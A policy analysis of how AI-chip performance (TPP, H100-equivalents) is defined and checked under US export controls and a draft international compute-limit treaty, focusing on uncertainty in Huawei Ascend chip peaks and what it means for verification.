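A data-centre chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which all the recent chips discussed here use. The second part, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92.

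### Whether vector units count

The definition specifies an operation, the multiply-accumulate, and a sum over all processing units. It does not mention matrix or vector units, so on a plain reading the total includes any vector unit that can multiply and add.

For Nvidia's chips, that reading gives results that US officials evidently do not intend. The 32-bit vector units in the H100 and H200 peak at 66.9 TFLOPS. Multiplied by 32 bits, that would add 2,141 to the H200's TPP, bringing it to about 17,970. But a US chip tariff of January 2026, whose text GOMSA (2026) reproduces, applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. These ranges seem chosen to cover the H200, which would exceed the TPP limit if the vector units counted.

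The H20 supports the same reading. Its leaked peak of 148 TFLOPS gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which 3A090.b begins, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold. Counting its 32-bit units as well would raise the TPP to between 3,630 and 3,780, well inside the controlled range. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule came out, so it probably took these limits into account.

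The assumption about manufacturers' claims probably explains the difference. Nvidia lists separate peaks for its matrix units and its ordinary vector units, while Huawei has published combined peaks since the 910B. Whether vector units count toward TPP then depends on how the manufacturer reports its peaks. The 32-core Ascend 950PR has a TPP of 486 × 16 = 7,776 by Huawei's count, or 49 percent of the H200's 15,832. Without the vector cores, whose share can be worked out from how Huawei's peaks change between formats, its TPP is about 6,920, or 44 percent. The second comparison is fairer because it leaves out the vector units of both chips.

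Until 2006, US regulators rated computers by a formula called CTP, which did not distinguish between architectures. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) says that CTP "arguably understates" vector supercomputers relative to machines built from many simpler processors. Officials had considered alternatives, from counting processors to including memory and interconnect bandwidth, but found that these raised problems of definition or required more from vendors.

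### Which differences cross a threshold

The table gives each chip's TPP under both readings. For Huawei's chips, the first column uses the core counts and clock rates worked out earlier, and the second uses the peaks that include vector cores.

| Chip | TPP, matrix units only | TPP with vector units |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | about 3,630 to 3,780 |
| Ascend 910B4 | 4,325 | 4,480 |
| Ascend 910B3 | 4,719 | 5,008 |
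| Ascend 910B2 | 5,662 | 6,016 |
| Ascend 910B1 | 6,062 | 6,400 |
| Ascend 950PR, 28 cores | 6,056 | 6,800 |
| Ascend 950PR, 32 cores | 6,921 | 7,776 |
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 7,786 | 8,752 |
| Ascend 910C, 24 cores per die | 11,325 | 12,032 |
| Ascend 910C, 25 cores per die | 12,124 | 12,880 |
| H200 | 15,832 | about 17,970 |

The disputes over the peaks of the 910C and the 950 make no legal difference. The 910C's published peaks give a TPP of about 11,300 to 12,900, which is more than twice the 4,800 threshold and far below the January 2026 rule's limit of 21,000. Every version of the 950 also falls between those two thresholds by any method of counting.

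The 910B3's TPP exceeds the 4,800 threshold only if the vector cores are counted. But if the 666-square-millimetre compute die is the only logic die that counts, the chip's performance density is 7.1 even without them, so it still falls under 3A090.a. The 910B4 is closer to the density threshold of 5.92. Without the vector cores, and at the lower of the two clock rates in Huawei's documents, its TPP is 3,932 and its density 5.91. It would then move to 3A090.b, which also requires a licence for China. The classification can therefore depend on the die area, which Huawei never published and which these calculations take from an enthusiast's photographs.

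Small errors matter most for a chip that its maker designed to fit under a threshold. A peak of 150 TFLOPS instead of 148 would raise the H20's TPP to 2,400 and bring it within 3A090.b. For MetaX's C500, the published peaks of 128, 240 and 280 TFLOPS give TPPs of 2,048, 3,840 and 4,480. At either of the higher values, 3A090 would cover any data-centre chip of normal size. At the lowest, 3A090 would cover the C500 only if its logic die area was 640 square millimetres or less.

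### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Before then, officials presumed they would deny licences to export such chips to China. They now review applications case by case when the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s and the exporter meets a list of conditions. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. It applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must first pass through US territory to qualify.

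The applicant must submit five specifications:

- TPP
- total memory bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth, meaning the rate at which the chip exchanges data with everything outside its package except memory
- the capacity of the memory inside the package
- peak power consumption at maximum TPP

It must also explain any change in these figures since the model first shipped. The rules also use TPP to measure volume. The total TPP of a product's chips sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that product shipped to US customers.

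Before export, a laboratory must review every shipment, though it can test a representative sample from each batch rather than every chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not have a financial stake in any party to the deal, or be controlled by a company from Macau or from a group of countries that includes China. It certifies that the TPP, both bandwidths and the memory capacity are "at or below" the figures in the application, and the exporter passes the certificate to the bureau. The certification does not cover power consumption. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

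According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the tests verify a chip's "performance and security". The rule itself requires the laboratory to confirm technical capabilities and functions. It sets no security test and does not prescribe a test method, a sample size or a margin of error.

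### What the laboratory can confirm

To certify that a chip's TPP is "at or below" a given figure, a laboratory must establish an upper limit, but a speed test gives only a lower limit. If an H200 reached 80 to 85 percent of its peak, as H100s typically do, the test would show only that its TPP is at least 12,700 to 13,500. The laboratory also needs the three terms of the peak formula, and much of that information has to come from the manufacturer.

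This is a minor weakness for the H200. The chip would have to be 33 percent faster than declared to reach 21,000, and a gap that large would be hard to hide from a laboratory that could read the core count and clock speed.

AMD's MI325X apparently falls in the January 2026 tariff's second window, which covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100. If so, a peak only 1 percent higher would put the chip over the export limit. No matrix benchmark could settle a difference that small, so the laboratory would be checking AMD's calculation of the peak more than the chip itself.

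Under the rule, the exporter chooses the laboratory and reports its name and address to the bureau, not to the public. Officials don't seem to have announced which laboratories have done the work or what they found.

### How the rule has worked

The testing requirement has had little use so far. In February 2026 the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* attributed the delay to guardrails built into the process. Abdullahi's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* also cited the Chinese government's failure to accept the licence terms or the detour through the United States.

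By July a few chips had arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries. The US licences are understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

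The known problems concern buyers and officials, not the chips' performance, so laboratory tests of the chips would not have revealed them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. In November, Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarised a New York Times report that the department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company, to assemble H200 servers.

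### The Ascend guidance of May 2025

US officials have also classified chips without a filing from the maker. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (13 May 2025) lists Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips that meet the 3A090 thresholds. It warns companies worldwide that using these chips without authorisation risks fines or imprisonment.

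The bureau's guidance contains no evidence about the three chips' performance, such as TPP, peak throughput, die area or test results. The bureau's legal argument is that chips this powerful from Chinese designers were probably designed with US software or made on equipment that depends on US technology, so producing them probably required a US licence. Officials presume a violation unless a company can show that the licence exists.

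Outside evidence supports the classification of two of the three chips. The 910C's TPP is well above 4,800. The faster versions of the 910B also exceed that threshold, and the slower ones qualify through their performance density. The guidance offers no comparable evidence for the 910D, so readers have to rely on the bureau's judgment. Officials may have had teardowns or intelligence that they chose not to publish.

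Four months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security had explained why it did not want chip factories to rely on customers' claims about performance. A customer can misstate what a chip will do, a contract may bar the factory from examining the design file, and performance is hard to judge from that file anyway. A buyer can also order modest dies and have another company combine them into a package that exceeds the threshold. The bureau therefore told factories to presume that any advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a. A factory can rebut the presumption with a transistor count below 30 billion, which it can estimate by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process. A datasheet from a designer the bureau has approved is also enough.

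### What would carry over to an agreement between rivals

The counting rule would be the easiest part of the US definition to reuse. Two governments could agree to count multiply-accumulate operations, multiply by bit length, use the dense peak and sum over all dies without showing each other any chips. They would have to state whether vector units count, which the US text leaves to custom. They would also have to replace the assumption that declared figures can be compared with advertised ones. Nvidia could hardly declare a low TPP to officials while advertising a higher one to customers, but a chip that a state builds for its own use may have no customers or brochure.

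Sampling would also carry over if the inspectors choose the chips, as the laboratory does under the January 2026 rule. If the owner chose them, it could submit only chips from its slowest bin. The requirement to explain changed specifications would also be useful, because a firmware update can raise a clock limit after the test. The independence requirement would need rewriting, because China would not regard a US laboratory as neutral between the two countries, even if the laboratory had no stake in the sale. A joint laboratory, or one in a third country, might be acceptable to both.

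Nvidia delivers its chips to a laboratory and answers questions about them because it can't sell them to China otherwise, and every week of delay costs it money. A government bound by a treaty would not have this motive. If it already has its chips, it loses nothing by stalling, and the chips it makes at home never pass through customs, where they could be held. A treaty would need some other penalty for failing to supply a figure.

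At the end of its May 2025 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security promises not to pursue anyone who obtains a Chinese chip solely to determine its technical capabilities, including by destructive testing. An outside laboratory could therefore buy an Ascend and measure it without Huawei's cooperation or the risk of a US penalty. The laboratory would learn what that one chip can do, but not which bins make up the rest of Huawei's stock.

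## Compute limits between states: what an error in the peak does

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals for limiting computing power between rival states. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people, and it drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. To make this enforceable, it also limits how many chips anyone may keep outside monitored facilities, and that limit depends partly on each chip's peak.

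### The unit and the limit

The draft defines one H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOPS in FP16, or a TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16 bits). A set of chips is a "covered chip cluster" if its total computing capacity or total memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job. Governments must put every covered cluster in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. The limit applies to each cluster, not to a whole state, but governments may not split larger clusters to get under it.

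Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 15,824 TFLOPS. A single H100 has a TPP of 15,824, because TPP multiplies a chip's peak TFLOPS by the bit length of the operation, which is 16 for FP16. The draft gives both figures, so a careless reader could take the limit to be one chip.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s partly because of training times. At 50 percent utilization in FP8, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach the monitored level of 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. A cluster just under the limit would take about as long.

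The draft has no rule for chips without a datasheet. Governments must register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in covered clusters, and update the list every 90 days. They don't have to declare core counts, clock rates or peaks, so officials would have to look up a peak for each type. They would find several different peaks for the Ascend 910C.

The draft uses the US formula for TPP and, like that formula, doesn't specify whether vector units count. It also leaves out the US rule that the highest value applies when number formats give different results. The top bin of the Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,752 in FP16 and 8,272 in FP8, so it could count as 0.55 or 0.52 of an H100.

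### What the 910C's range changes

Scher and colleagues do not apply their limit to the 910C, but dividing 15,824 TFLOPS by the chip's peak gives the largest number of chips that would pass the computing test. The chip's published peaks range from 708 to 805 TFLOPS, depending on how many cores are active and whether the vector cores are included.

| Peak assumed (TFLOPS) | H100-equivalents per chip | 910Cs allowed in an unmonitored cluster | Fleet of 100,000, in H100-equivalents |
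|---|---|---|---|
| 708 | 0.716 | 22 | 71,600 |
| 752 | 0.760 | 21 | 76,000 |
| 805 | 0.814 | 19 | 81,400 |

The choice of peak changes the limit by three chips. If a laboratory kept 22 chips on the assumption that each had a peak of 708 TFLOPS, but the true peak was 805, it would have 17.9 H100-equivalents instead of 16. At 50 percent utilization in a 16-bit format, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 1,310 days instead of 1,460.

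The difference would often not matter, because accelerators usually come in servers of eight. At any of the three peaks, two servers (16 chips) are under the limit and three (24 chips) are over it. The difference also doesn't matter for large systems such as Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix, which is at least 17 times the limit.

For a fleet of 100,000 chips, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is about 9,800 H100-equivalents, or more than 600 clusters of 16. The draft does not limit a state's total stock, but it allows a cap on annual chip production, which negotiators might express in H100-equivalents.

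Mistakes about what a figure refers to do far more damage. In the next table, the 910C really has a peak of 752 TFLOPS.

| Mistake | Figures compared (TFLOPS) | 910Cs allowed | True capacity of that cluster (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 752 and 989 | 21 | 16.0 |
| Taking one die for the whole package | 376 and 989 | 42 | 31.9 |
| Using the H100's sparse peak as the unit | 752 and 1,979 | 42 | 31.9 |
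| Comparing the 910C's INT8 peak with the H100's FP16 peak | 1,504 and 989 | 10 | 7.6 |

Using a 4-bit peak can make the error even larger. Dividing the Ascend 950's top MXFP4 peak of 2,007 TFLOPS by the H100's FP16 peak of 989 TFLOPS makes the chip appear equal to about two H100s, almost four times the result when both peaks are in FP16.

Clear drafting can prevent all of these mistakes. Scher and colleagues already specify the dense peak and would only need to add that a chip means a complete package and that both sides of a comparison must use the same bit length. The 14 percent range in the 910C's peak is harder to remove by drafting, because Huawei probably sells more than one bin and both ways of counting are defensible.

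The 910C's peak does not affect its cluster limit under the draft, because the memory test is stricter. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and each 910C has 128, so ten 910Cs reach the limit and an eleventh exceeds it. The computing test would be stricter only if the chip's FP16 peak were above 1,582 TFLOPS, more than twice Huawei's figure. Memory also sets the limit for the 910B, at 20 chips, and for the 96-gigabyte Ascend 950DT, at 13.

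Scher and colleagues added the memory test to stop people from spreading a forbidden training run over many small clusters. A chip's memory is also easy for inspectors to check. The peak would matter again if negotiators dropped this test or limited whole fleets by computing capacity, or if a chip had little memory for its speed.

### Why chip counts are less certain than peaks

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of Huawei's computing power. Epoch converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's dense FP8 peak by the H100's, which is 1,979 TFLOPS. The 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch divides its FP16 peak by the H100's FP16 peak of 989 TFLOPS instead. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but describes it as a comparison in FP8 or INT8.

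The 910C counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents in both INT8 and FP16 if its peaks are 1,504 TOPS and 752 TFLOPS. Google's TPU v4, by contrast, runs INT8 no faster than 16-bit work, so it counts as half as many H100-equivalents at 8-bit as at 16-bit.

Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. The 2026 total consists of 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million chips from the 950 series. At Epoch's 1 PFLOPS in FP8, the 950s account for about 541,000 H100-equivalents. That leaves 339,000 for the 910Cs, or 0.79 each, so Epoch apparently assumed a peak of about 780 TFLOPS, the figure that SemiAnalysis's system total implies. (This assumes that Epoch's median estimates can simply be added together.)

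Changing the 910C's peak from 708 to 805 TFLOPS would add about 42,000 H100-equivalents to the 2026 total. The number of 910Cs is much less certain. Epoch starts with the high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before US controls on it took effect, and subtracts what Huawei had used by the end of 2025:

- 13 million stacks × 80 percent for Huawei = 10.4 million
- 300,000 910Bs at 5 stacks each = 1.5 million used
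- 610,000 910Cs at 10 stacks each = 6.1 million used
- remainder = 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 910Cs

The chips hold four and eight stacks, but Epoch assumes a fifth of packages fail, so each finished chip requires five or ten. The result is very sensitive to Huawei's share of the stockpile. If that share were 70 percent instead of 80, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000 910Cs, and at 90 percent it would be enough for 410,000.

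The other 150,000 of the 430,000 chips depend on an estimate of smuggled memory. Epoch took the unusually high revenue of two distributors, assumed it came from smuggled memory sold at $15 per gigabyte, and assigned 80 percent of that memory to Huawei. It calls the result "highly speculative" and treats it as a scenario. Those 150,000 chips represent about 114,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the difference between using the lowest and highest values for the 910C's peak.

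Epoch gives confidence intervals for its production estimates. In its median estimate, Huawei's 2026 output is below 4 percent of Nvidia's, and the share reaches 6 percent at the extremes of the intervals. Part of that spread comes from uncertainty about Nvidia. Epoch's wider database of chip sales relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

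Estimates for a single site can be even less certain. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, without an error range. Epoch inferred the site's power from satellite images of the cooling equipment. It then inferred the computing capacity from that power, the chips Huawei had available and their efficiency. It believes the site contains 910Bs and 910Cs.

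In August 2026 the images showed a newly completed building with coloured streaks over some of its cooling fans, which suggests that the fans were turning. Epoch concluded that the building was in operation and raised its estimate for the site from 41,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000. If Huawei was only testing the fans, the earlier figure would still be right. Epoch also assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If all the racks were in use, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

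By comparison, if every chip at Horinger were a 910C and Epoch had assumed 780 TFLOPS, the total would range only from about 73,500 to about 83,600, depending on the peak used.

The type of chip also affects how much compute a site gets from its power. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, with 221 megawatts of power and an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch believes that its chips are 910Cs and that ByteDance may own them. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on 1,246 megawatts. If the Chinese site's chips were as efficient as those in Memphis, it would have about 262,000 H100-equivalents on the same power. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents a separate dataset of chip clusters, reports that Epoch could not find power ratings for some Chinese chips, even when it knew the model.

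The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to verify future AI agreements. For counting chips, serial numbers and factory records would be better, and the draft would give inspectors both. With a reliable count, a larger share of the remaining uncertainty would come from the peak.

### Who gains from a high or low figure

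Under a cap on computing power, a state wants low figures for its own chips and high ones for its rival's. China could argue that the 910C's peak is 708 TFLOPS, because the treaty's figure for the H100 leaves out vector units. The United States could reply that Huawei publishes 752, and that a 910C with 25 active cores per die could reach 805. All three figures have a sound basis, so the two governments could disagree in good faith.

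These incentives can reverse when an agreement bases future allowances on existing stocks. Under the draft, production caps should leave room to replace ageing chips. If states replace old chips with new ones of equal total computing capacity, the owner wants a high figure for the old chips and a low one for the new. Using Huawei's FP16 peaks, a 910C at 752 TFLOPS counts as 1.55 Ascend 950DTs at 486. An owner who rated the 910C at 805 and counted only the 950DT's cube cores, at 433, could claim 1.86 950DTs for each 910C. The treaty should require the same counting rule for old and new chips.

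The draft's dispute procedure might not settle such an argument. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. The complaint can then go to an Executive Council, which may ask the treaty's technical body to gather documents and hold closed sessions. But the council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either could block a ruling about its own chips.

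### Possible ways to agree on a figure

Scher and colleagues leave many technical details to annexes that nobody has written yet. The remedies below could go in a chip annex but are not in their draft.

The simplest option would be a table listing how many chips of each model an unmonitored cluster may contain. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the draft cites as a precedent, listed by name the warships to be scrapped. For the 910C, negotiators would only have to choose a number between 19 and 22 and would not have to agree on the chip's peak.

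For fleet totals, the states could agree on a range and use its midpoint. For the 910C, the midpoint is 0.765 H100-equivalents, at most about 6 percent from either end of the range.

For chip models outside the table, owners could declare the number of dies, active cores per die, operations per cycle in each format, highest clock rate and memory. The treaty's technical body would then calculate the peak with a fixed formula. This is better than asking owners for the peak itself, because inspectors can check several of the declared values on a running chip and anyone can check the multiplication.

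Joint tests could catch false declarations. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on nuclear arms, the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights, and had to supply any equipment needed to read it. For chips, both sides could watch the same test program run on samples that the inspectors choose by serial number. If a share q of the fleet is faster than declared, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is:

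1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the fleet is faster, a sample of 59 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one faster chip. For a large fleet, the required sample size hardly depends on the total number of chips. The sample only helps if inspectors can tell which chips are faster, and speed tests on the 910C haven't been precise enough to separate its two likely bins. Inspectors would also need to count cores and measure clock rates.

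A conservative default would give owners a reason to cooperate. The draft already counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Similarly, officials could assume that an undocumented chip performs as many operations per square millimetre of compute die as an H100. The 910C's two dies total about 1,332 square millimetres, so officials would assign it a peak of about 1,620 TFLOPS, and only nine could stay in an unmonitored cluster under the computing test. Huawei could raise that limit to at least 19 by documenting the chip. Officials would have to update the reference chip, since newer designs can perform more operations per square millimetre than the H100, and states with less advanced factories would probably call the default unfair.

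The table would need revising when a maker released a new bin or number format. The draft restricts research into faster AI chips, but a company can sell a faster bin of an existing design without new research. The technical body can propose new definitions, but either the United States or China can veto them. In an emergency, its head can change the size of a covered cluster for 30 days, but the draft doesn't mention changing the rating of a single chip.

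The Ascend 960 shows why the number format matters. Huawei originally promised 2 PFLOPS in FP8, equivalent to about one H100. If the 960PR keeps that FP8 rate but reaches about 8 PFLOPS in FP4, it would count as one H100 in FP8 and two in FP4. A treaty that always used the highest TPP would cover this case without an amendment.

### Secrecy, samples and firmware

States may refuse to reveal how many chips they have in each bin, because those numbers show how many dies have defects and so how well a factory is doing. Confidential reporting would not solve this under the current draft, which requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. China could avoid disclosing its bins by accepting the highest figure, 805 TFLOPS, for every 910C. That would raise the official size of its fleet by 7 percent compared with using 752, which China might find acceptable.

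Scrutiny can also increase secrecy. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* explains that Epoch withholds some data so that owners are less likely to start removing information from public documents. Epoch did this after reports that coverage by American think tanks had made China less open. A treaty would create stronger reasons for secrecy, so governments can't count on today's public evidence remaining available.

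Even a random sample is unrepresentative if the fastest chips are missing from the register. Finding undeclared chips requires factory records, intelligence, informants and surprise inspections, all of which the draft includes.

Inspectors in monitored facilities could look for unexplained increases in power use to catch a firmware update that raises clock rates after a test. The draft would also let the technical body restrict how fast chips run. Neither approach works for small clusters outside those facilities, where it would be safer to count every core on the die and use the highest clock rate found on any chip of the same design. For the 910C, 25 cores per die at 1.85 GHz again gives 805 TFLOPS, although a later update could still exceed that clock rate.

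### Peak or delivered speed

There is a good case that peak throughput is the wrong thing to limit, since the treaty is meant to control how quickly someone can train a model. The treaty would treat 16 H100s and 21 910Cs as equal, but the two-year figure for the H100s assumes FP8, which the 910C lacks. At the same 50 percent utilization in BF16, the 910Cs would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, unless their owner found a way to train in INT8.

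Li and colleagues argue that a specification can't show how much computing power a chip delivers, because heat, faults, other users and network layout all change the chip's speed. They therefore want to meter running chips.

But informed sources disagree even about whether to adjust the figures for Huawei's chips up or down. Epoch thinks that Ascends probably deliver less than their H100-equivalents suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Li and colleagues' overall score for the 910B is 31 percent lower when they calculate it from specifications than when they use benchmarks, so switching to their benchmarks would raise it by about 45 percent. This is weak evidence about the chip's speed, because the score covers more than matrix throughput and Li and colleagues are promoting their own unit of measurement. It does suggest that two governments could argue over a benchmark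 for a long time.

A limit on delivered speed would also be easier to manipulate. A state under a cap could run inefficient software during a test to make its chips look slow, whereas people who rent out computing power have a reason to overstate it, as Li and colleagues point out. Better software could later raise the delivered speed without any change to the hardware, as it apparently did for attention on the 910C. A peak needs no agreed workload and stays the same when software improves. It is also a ceiling on what the chip can do, so it is a safer basis for a limit than an average of the chip's past performance.

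A peak's main weakness is that it doesn't measure the rest of the chip. Counting only Huawei chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Epoch estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output is nearly 200 times Huawei's in peak operations but only 71 times in memory bandwidth. Negotiators could reduce this problem by limiting a second hardware property, as Scher and colleagues do with memory capacity. Inspectors can check memory capacity and bandwidth without agreeing on which AI model to run.
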